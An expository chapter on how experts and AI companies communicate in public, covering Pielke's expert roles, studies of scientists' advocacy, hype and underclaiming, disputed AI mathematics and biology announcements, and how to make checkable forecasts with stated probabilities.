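Experts who stay within their field still have to decide what kind of help they are offering. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described four roles in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). The last column of the table applies them to the case of a health minister in 2016 considering whether to train fewer radiologists.

| Role | What the expert does | What a computer scientist might tell the minister |
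|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and takes no part in the decision | "Our paper on image recognition is available to everyone." |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that decision-makers ask | "The software did well on this type of scan. Nobody has tested it on the others." |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | "Stop training radiologists." |
| Honest broker | Sets out the range of options and their consequences | "You could keep the places, cut some, or review them every year. Here is what happens in each case if the software arrives late." |

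Pielke considers all four roles legitimate and thinks the choice should depend on the dispute. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading, and a pure scientist or science arbiter can help them. In a dispute such as the one over abortion, people disagree about values, so more facts will not settle it, and experts who join in are either advocates or honest brokers. Pielke mainly objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts push one option while claiming only to report the science. Hinton was open about what he wanted, but by calling his forecast "completely obvious", he made his advice sound like a technical finding.

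A common objection to Pielke is that values enter every role. *To Post or Not to Post* calls purely neutral description impossible, because researchers choose their data and bring assumptions to it, and because publishing a finding changes the behaviour it describes. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more precisely in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. To declare software "as good as a radiologist", for example, researchers must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer.

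Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. This works well for a figure such as the share of cancers that the software misses, although somebody still has to choose which errors to measure. It works less well in an interview, where people want a yes or a no.

Every role involves value judgments, even that of the honest broker, who decides which options deserve a mention. Pielke thought that committees with varied members make better honest brokers than individuals do. The differences between roles still matter to the listener, because a minister can allow for a value judgment that an expert has disclosed, and can tell a list of options from a recommendation.

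### Whether advocacy costs experts credibility

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect to lose people's trust. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the concern about losing credibility with the public from the concern about losing it with other scientists, who might doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. The main experiments measure only what the public thinks.

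John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2017. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Some versions of the post described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, Wilson urged unspecified action on climate change, called for lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants. His credibility dropped noticeably only when he advocated nuclear power.

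One of the researchers explains the experiment's limits in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Participants never saw the interview itself, and none of the posts was openly partisan. Wilson was an older white man, so the public might be less tolerant of other scientists. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to treat it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

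In a follow-up that looked beyond nuclear power, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017, *Controversy matters*) surveyed 2,453 Americans about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist gave only information, proposed an uncontroversial solution, or proposed a controversial one. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended in large part on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

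Newer studies of protest, which is more confrontational, have found mixed results. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a legal march or an act of civil disobedience against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist took part. Taking part did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but neither endorsement nor participation turned people against drilling or raised support for the activists. Thürmer and colleagues point out that the design lacked a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether.

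They filled this gap with two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 Americans read about a scientist arrested for blocking trains and another who only taught and did research. Participants again rated the activist lower, and some of the distrust spread to the activist's whole field.

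The first of these experiments may be weaker evidence about rallies than it seems, because participants may have been reacting to statements in the profiles. The activist's profile included a statement that there was no strong divide between the scientist's research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Each participant also saw both profiles, which invites a comparison people rarely make in ordinary life.

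Endorsing a candidate for office has done far more damage. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told a random half of 4,260 Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Among Donald Trump's supporters, this reduced trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations. When Zhang offered articles about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked against new variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for Nature's fell from 37% to 23%. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though much less. The endorsement had almost no effect on participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

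*You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* gives AI experts similar advice. Concern about AI is not yet partisan in America, so an expert on its risks can have followers from both parties. Posting about an unrelated partisan issue will alienate some of them and may tie AI safety to one party. The post relies on a hypothetical example, but Zhang's experiment supports its argument.

A technologist can probably recommend a policy in their own field without losing much credibility, unless the policy is divisive, but should think hard before endorsing a candidate. However, the participants in these experiments were American, and the scientists they evaluated were mostly climate scientists. None of the experiments tested an executive who advocates a policy that would benefit the company.

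### What an expert may leave unsaid

Honesty does not require experts to say everything they think. A researcher can keep quiet about a half-formed worry, or about how she votes, without deceiving anybody. An omission becomes misleading when the speaker can foresee that listeners will draw a false conclusion from it.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how he had defended open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. In print he tended to argue that they help innovation spread, though he was motivated largely by a fear that a few AI companies would become too powerful. He believes both arguments, so he wrote nothing false, but his readers missed the chance to examine the one that mattered more to him.

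The same test applies to unpopular views. An expert who thinks AI may well kill everyone, or that such fears are nonsense, need not bring it up in an interview about medical software. In an interview about AI safety, listeners will make assumptions about her opinion, so she should either state it or say that she would rather not. Declining to answer is honest because listeners know she is withholding her opinion.

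Employees have less freedom. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. In 2025, Bagiński and Buteau's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* started a public dispute on the online forum LessWrong about whether employees should speak out while they still have the job. The post was about people who join AI companies to make the technology safer, despite believing that the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. Bagiński and Buteau urged them to say so publicly and to support a ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

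Several employees of AI companies commented on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. One from Google DeepMind rejected the proposal because a ban was politically unrealistic. They also expected public statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce safety researchers' influence inside the company. Someone who kept calling the industry reckless on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might lose their job after repeatedly ignoring instructions. The employee thought audiences should always assume that company representatives are holding something back, but conceded that some people would not, and would draw wrong conclusions.

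A critic answered that politicians look to insiders to learn whether the danger is real, and take their silence as reassurance. Cheerful interviews about technical progress give the impression that scientists have the problem under control. In the critic's view, researchers should leave a company that won't let them mention in passing that the world would be better off stopping, and say that this is why they left.

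Another commenter, who works on improving Anthropic's models, favoured a decades-long global moratorium over the current course and had found it easy to say such things inside the company. Another opposed a ban or pause but wanted OpenAI and other companies to let employees argue for one. So an employee's silence does not prove that they are hiding something, since some disagree with the ban, as the Google DeepMind employee pointed out.

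The critic is right about interviews, though. Listeners cannot allow for a restriction they don't know about. An employee could begin by saying, "I'm here to discuss my technical work, and my employer limits what I can say about policy." The employee would lose little influence by saying this, and it would stop people from mistaking silence for approval. An employee who may not say even that much should turn the interview down.

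### Joint statements

People who hesitate to speak alone can sign a statement with others. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said they hoped to open up discussion because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

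People who sign a statement endorse only its text, not everything the organisers or other signers believe. Those who signed this statement accepted that AI poses a risk of extinction and that the world should treat this as a priority. They did not have to agree on a probability, a date, how the disaster would happen, or a policy, which helps explain why so many prominent people signed. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none of those three company heads signed it.

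Because the statement is so short, readers cannot tell how far its signers agree. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%, as can people who want to halt the technology and people who want to build it first. The company heads who signed could also keep building without breaking any promise.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the LessWrong dispute, the Google DeepMind employee had doubted that more than 50 of the thousands of people at AI companies would publicly ask for all the companies, including their own, to be shut down. The letter does not refute this, since people can want the means to slow down without wanting to stop, but it shows that many employees will take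 a public position if the request is moderate and their colleagues sign too.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, according to The Next Web (November 2026), *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety (November 2026), *AISN #86*.

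A statement signed by a broad alliance attracts attention but is harder to interpret. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic is moving too fast, and an accelerationist because they find its warnings hypocritical. The phrase "not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is worse than its rivals or that no company building such AI is safe, and a customer choosing between products needs to know which.

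The number of signatures on a joint statement adds less evidence than it appears to, because the signers endorse one text and may have influenced each other. A bare list of names also leaves no room for Gerken's disclaimer, so a psychologist's signature looks the same as a computer scientist's. Organisers could print each signer's field, employer and any stake in a competitor. Signers can also publish a few lines saying how likely they think the danger is and what they want done about it.

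## Describing a result without overstating or understating it

Technologists' public claims often start with a result, such as a test score, a clinical trial or a proof. These claims should be the easiest to get right because the evidence already exists, but they can mislead people even when every word is true. Speakers who are anxious to avoid hype can also describe a system as weaker than it is.

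### What counts as hype

The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science or of the evidence for them. People often use the word more broadly, for almost any excited claim. In technology, hype means exaggerating benefits, readiness or certainty in a way that is inappropriate given the audience and how they will use the claim.

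Intemann distinguishes hype from fraud. Theranos, an American start-up, said it could run many medical tests on one drop of blood. She calls this fraud because the company made up claims about what its technology could do, though some writers call it hype. Rules against scientific misconduct already cover such cases. Hype can occur even when the research is sound and nobody intends to deceive, because the fault lies in how people communicate the research.

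She then asks what makes an exaggeration inappropriate, since scientists can't avoid going beyond their evidence whenever they draw a general conclusion. Patients and investors also want to know what will happen next, which no experiment has yet shown, and anyone who explains a study in a few paragraphs must leave most of it out. A rule against saying more than the data show would prohibit nearly all public communication about science, good or bad.

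Her standard rests on two value judgments, one of which is about what the audience needs. Scientists may want to be accurate, be understood, help people predict, arouse interest and earn trust, and these aims can conflict. Experts who review a grant application can judge its promises for themselves, so some enthusiasm does little harm. Patients usually can't judge such promises, and they may badly want them to be true.

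How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as Rudner argued in 1953. In 2020, several national leaders promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on a few small studies. People with lupus, who needed the drug, then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments.

In 2016, for example, Gary Steinberg, who led a Stanford trial of stem cells for stroke, told the Washington Post that "one seventy-one-year-old wheelchair-bound patient was walking again". Intemann does not dispute that the patient was walking, and Steinberg also warned against "overselling" the results. But the trial was designed to test safety and had 18 patients and no comparison group, so it could not show that the stem cells had enabled anyone to walk. Six patients had serious complications, including one case of bleeding around the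 brain that the researchers said was definitely caused by the treatment.

Steinberg's sentence gives another stroke researcher a reason to run a larger trial, but it sounds like proof that the treatment works to a family thinking of paying a private clinic. If they act on that mistake, they could lose their savings or the patient could be harmed. So the same true words can be acceptable at a conference and hype in a newspaper. Steinberg could have told the Post, "One patient who used a wheelchair can now walk. We don't know whether the treatment was the reason, because we had no untreated patients for comparison, and six of the 18 had serious complications."

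Intemann uses "hype" only for optimistic exaggeration and calls the pessimistic kind "alarmism". In 1995 American news agencies reported that calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug, might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%, and some patients stopped taking their medicine. The figure came from real studies, but of short-acting versions at unusually high doses, and the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease.

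An article can give equal space to benefits and risks and still overstate or understate them. One study found that 61% of North American news articles about the gene-editing tool CRISPR discussed its risks or uncertainties, and the researchers welcomed this balance. Intemann is more critical because the articles focused on medicine, although farming applications were closer to use, and many singled out designer babies, a more speculative worry than unintended changes to DNA.

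This account leaves room for dispute about what counts as hype, but people who disagree about how much hope to offer a stroke patient can still agree that the trial had no comparison group. Stating such facts lets listeners judge the result by their own values.

### Words with two meanings

A single word can exaggerate a result as much as a headline can. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of an AI program. The name doesn't change what the program does, so a programmer who uses one is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince himself or anyone else that this part of the program did some of the work of understanding.

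McDermott worried mostly that programmers would fool themselves. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, extend his complaint to words that now reach everybody. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that evokes its everyday meaning, while keeping the technical meaning to fall back on if somebody objects. Speakers can do this unintentionally, but LaCroix and colleagues still hold them responsible if they could have foreseen the misunderstanding.

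| Term | What a listener may understand | Narrow technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving things that aren't there | False or invented output |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the answer |
| Agent | Somebody with intentions and responsibilities | A program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools until it meets a stopping condition |
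| Alignment | Sharing human values | Training on a stand-in for those values, such as people's ratings of answers |

The title of the paper that popularised "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps, says that the method "Elicits Reasoning", but the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Far more people see a title than a caveat on a later page. In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) argues that such terms do no harm among specialists, who know the terms' limits, but become misleading when they spread to journalism and politics.

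LaCroix and colleagues recommend literal, technical descriptions instead, but these can also mislead. They describe a language model's output as a statistically likely sequence of text. A listener could easily conclude from this that the model can't do anything difficult, but some models have proved new theorems. Rehak wrote that commonly used neural networks have hundreds or thousands of artificial neurons, each with tens or hundreds of connections. That makes a few million connections at most, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable weights.

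It is usually better to describe what the system did, for example that a model answers more test questions correctly when it first writes out intermediate steps. People who disagree about whether this is reasoning can accept that description, and a hospital or school can use it.

### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) coined the term "underclaiming" for saying that a system does less than the evidence shows. He found many examples in research on language software, and thought researchers often underclaimed because they wanted to resist hype.

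In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading software by adding text that fooled the programs but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. Two years later, a newer system scored 89 and 69. On the altered version, it fell 31 points short of a perfect score, about half the earlier system's 61. Other researchers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

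Published analyses of language models often lagged behind the newest models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Anyone who compared the latest successes with the latest published failures was therefore comparing newer models with older ones.

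Some tests consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by design, so its score doesn't measure its general ability.

Bowman expected critics' emphasis on weaknesses to backfire, even if it was meant to discourage companies from using harmful software. A company that finds software useful for sorting job applications has little reason to trust an expert who insists that the software understands nothing. It may then ignore the expert's accurate warning that the software discriminates. Governments that think the technology is weak also won't prepare for stronger versions.

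He proposed that people who report a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. The rule covers only failures, because developers usually carry a model's successes over to the next one and try to remove its failures.

Later progress has supported Bowman's argument. He expected improvement over decades, and much of it came within five years. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao thought in October 2025 that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was speeding up tedious jobs such as literature searches. Seven months later, an AI model disproved a famous conjecture. Tao's view was reasonable at the time, but anyone who repeated it in June 2026 without giving its date would have been underclaiming.

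One part of his rule has become harder to follow because companies keep their strongest models private for a time, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is much weaker than the best. They can at least name the model and give the date of the test, much as the engineers' code requires a date on professional reports.

### From paper to headline

Most people learn of a result from the news, and journalists often work from a press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration enters. The study covered 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories.

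The researchers looked for more direct advice and stronger causal claims than those in the paper, and for conclusions about people that the paper had drawn only about animals. Suppose a paper reports that people who eat more nuts have fewer heart attacks. "Nuts prevent heart attacks" is a stronger causal claim, because people who eat nuts may also smoke less, which could explain the difference.

| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases containing it | Share of news stories containing it when the press release did | Share of news stories containing it when the press release did not |
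|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

University press releases already contained much of the exaggeration that people tend to blame on journalists. The study by Sumner and colleagues could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same findings. It also measured exaggeration against the journal paper, so it missed any exaggeration in the paper itself. The study found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage.

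In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Rachel Adams and colleagues report a randomised trial of how edits to press releases affect news coverage. They used 312 releases from nine press offices and left some unchanged. In others, they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, added a statement about whether the study could show causation, or did both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

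When Adams and colleagues assigned a press release wording that matched the evidence, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% otherwise. The difference was small partly because many of the other releases used cautious wording anyway. When the researchers instead grouped releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. This larger difference is only a correlation, because press offices had some choice over the wording. Matching the claims to the evidence did not reduce coverage, and 55% of releases made the news either way.

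Scientists who insist on careful wording therefore probably lose little publicity, at least in health research. Neither study covered AI companies, which often announce results on a blog or social media without a paper that readers could compare the announcement with. The Leiden Declaration criticises this practice.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

OpenAI staff made a claim of this kind on social media in October 2025. The claim was about math problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,000 of them and marks each as open or solved.

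The work behind the claim was useful. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, used ChatGPT to look for earlier work on one of the problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to track down solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

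eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. After a fairly modest first post, Sellke wrote of ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that all of them had "been open for decades".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

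"Found" is ambiguous, because it can mean working out a solution or looking one up. "Listed as open" was true, and regular users of Bloom's website may have understood it, but Weil changed it to "previously unsolved", which was false. Each post left out a detail that readers of the next one needed, though there is no sign that anybody meant to deceive.

Some critics then overcorrected. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That makes the task sound trivial, but Bloom, who specialises in this kind of mathematics, had missed the papers. Bloom called GPT-5's literature searching "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

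Weil could have written: "GPT-5 tracked down existing papers that solve 10 Erdős problems a website had listed as open, and partial solutions to 11 more." This is slightly shorter than his original post, so the character limit did not prevent an accurate description.

OpenAI's researchers were more careful a month later. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) puts these finds in a chapter on "deep literature search", separate from the chapter on new results. The chapter on new results also covers Erdős problems, so GPT-5 was by then contributing new mathematics to them. Weil's post was still inaccurate, because people had already solved the ten problems it was about.

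The same report contains a good example of how to describe a result. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest value of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper was about how long the steps can be without any step lowering the value by more than the one before it. The first version proved that steps up to 1/L meet this condition, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro took about 17 minutes to prove the same for steps up to 1.5/L.

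Bubeck also reported that the paper's authors had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible figure, in a second version the model had not seen. He checked that the model had not searched the web, and said this was the first paper he had tried. He estimated that some experts could have matched GPT-5's improvement in hours and that most would have needed a few days. Readers can judge from these details what the model did and how much it mattered.

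The original mistake, taking a known result for a new one, was easy to repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate named Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof of Problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and urged others to search the literature harder. By January 4 he and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

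Even a new solution may be less impressive than "unsolved for decades" suggests. According to The Decoder, Tao has pointed out that Erdős's problems differ enormously in difficulty and that hardly anyone has seriously tried many of the easier ones. It also helps to know how many problems a system attempted. A team led by Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had examined 700 conjectures, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. These figures separate new solutions from existing ones and show how often the system found neither.

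### The unit-distance disproof

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a much more famous Erdős problem, and handled it very differently. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any fixed ε above zero, this number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best known arrangements were based on square grids. They produce more than n pairs, but when the count is written as a power of n, the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows.

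An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, states the result exactly: for some ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

After outside mathematicians had checked the proof, OpenAI published it with the announcement. Nine mathematicians also wrote a companion paper that discussed the result's importance and gave a simpler version of the argument. According to Quanta Magazine, one of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

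In October, OpenAI staff had made their announcement before asking the one person who could have answered their question, and who then raised the objection. In May, experts checked the mathematics before the announcement, so readers did not have to take the company's word for it. Readers still had to trust the company's account of how the model had worked, because the public had no access to the model. Outsiders could check every step of the proof, but they could not learn from it how many attempts had failed or how much the staff had helped.

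### Truth, novelty, significance and credit

Critics of a scientific announcement may be disputing quite different things, and each dispute needs its own kind of evidence.

| What critics dispute | Question | Relevant evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is it correct? | The proof, data or code | Outside mathematicians confirmed the unit-distance disproof |
| Novelty | Had somebody done it before? | Earlier work, published or not | Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems already had solutions |
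| Significance | Does it matter? | Experts' judgment and later use | Some mathematicians would have valued a proof of Erdős's conjecture more |
| Credit | Who did it? | Records of what people and software contributed | OpenAI named no human author of its disproof |

People often answer one objection with evidence that addresses a different one. A company told that its result isn't important might reply that experts have checked the proof, which supports the result's correctness but not its importance. Critics also confuse the two when they treat a modest result as a false one.

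Several experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. That was a reason to question the significance of OpenAI's counterexample, but not to doubt its proof. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

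Credit was less clear because the paper's only named author is OpenAI. According to Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen used the model, and Sellke and Sawhney verified its work. Readers would learn more from a list of these contributions than from the company's name.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as a benchmark for AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and the other medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve them harms mathematics.

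This objection is about significance, so checking more proofs cannot answer it. Experience so far supports both sides. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, enjoys turning AI's proofs into simpler and more general ones. Companies could partly answer the medallists' objection by publishing an explanation with each proof, like the companion paper in May.

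A dispute about novelty and credit arose in biology the same month. Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. According to CNN (October 2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

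Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). If so, the company may have made the discovery independently. But this reply does not answer Mestre's point about guidance, since Anthropic's own biologists could have steered the agents without seeing users' conversations.

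Neither side's argument casts doubt on the enzyme system's existence. Its significance was still uncertain in early October because nobody yet knew what it does. A better literature search would not have prevented the dispute, since the Copenhagen work was unpublished. Dated records of what the Copenhagen team had found and of the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents could settle more of the dispute.

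## Making forecasts in public and answering for them

Other mathematicians showed within hours that OpenAI's staff had misdescribed the ten Erdős problems. Listeners cannot check a forecast that quickly, because the evidence does not exist yet. They have to wait years, and by then few remember exactly what the speaker said. A forecaster therefore has a duty to make a claim that events can contradict, and to return to it once events have contradicted it.

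### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names an event, a date and a probability. "AGI is likely soon" has none of these. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, so a speaker can later choose one under which the forecast was right. "Soon" sets no deadline, and "likely" could mean 55% or 95%.

Leaving one detail out of a forecast is enough to cause a dispute over whether it came true. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, marks this one as missed. Altman could fairly object, because programmers were already handing some of their work to agents in 2025. He gave a date but did not say how many agents would have to be working, or at what tasks, for the forecast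 to count as correct.

A more precise forecast, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. People who stand to lose money still find gaps that an ordinary audience misses. A reader who offered to bet on a related claim about jobs, for example, wanted to settle what "knowledge work" meant and whether jobs that did not exist yet would count.

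Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI reaches this level when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. This is much clearer than "AGI", but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer.

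A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something that somebody will measure. The engineer who builds translation software could say, "I think there's a 70% chance that by December 2028 our software will make no more serious errors than our own translators on these 500 contracts." She would also have to say who will count the errors.

### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed scale for words such as "likely".

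| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale defines each phrase, but most readers have never seen it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people, eventually in 24 countries, what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Their answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, so people took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it did and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Printing the numbers next to the phrases brought the answers closer to the scale.

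Experts misread each other too when they put odds into words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Because the phrase was vague, his colleagues had agreed on it without noticing that they meant different odds. When he asked them, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

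*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends that doctors and patients be given a number alongside a word for probability. In a forecast, "likely, about 75%" takes no longer to say than "likely, in my view".

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Many experts avoid giving a range because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, everyone read a figure about one of three topics, such as British unemployment, which the text put at 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a range (for unemployment, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number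 could be somewhat higher or lower.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and barely changed trust in the people who produced it (0.03). The vague statement lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source. So experts who say "there is some uncertainty" instead of giving a range may cause the loss of trust they fear.

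The word "estimated" did not reduce readers' trust, but it also did not convey uncertainty. The number seemed no less certain to people who read the word than to people who didn't.

In the BBC experiment in October 2019, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a real article. Those who read that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

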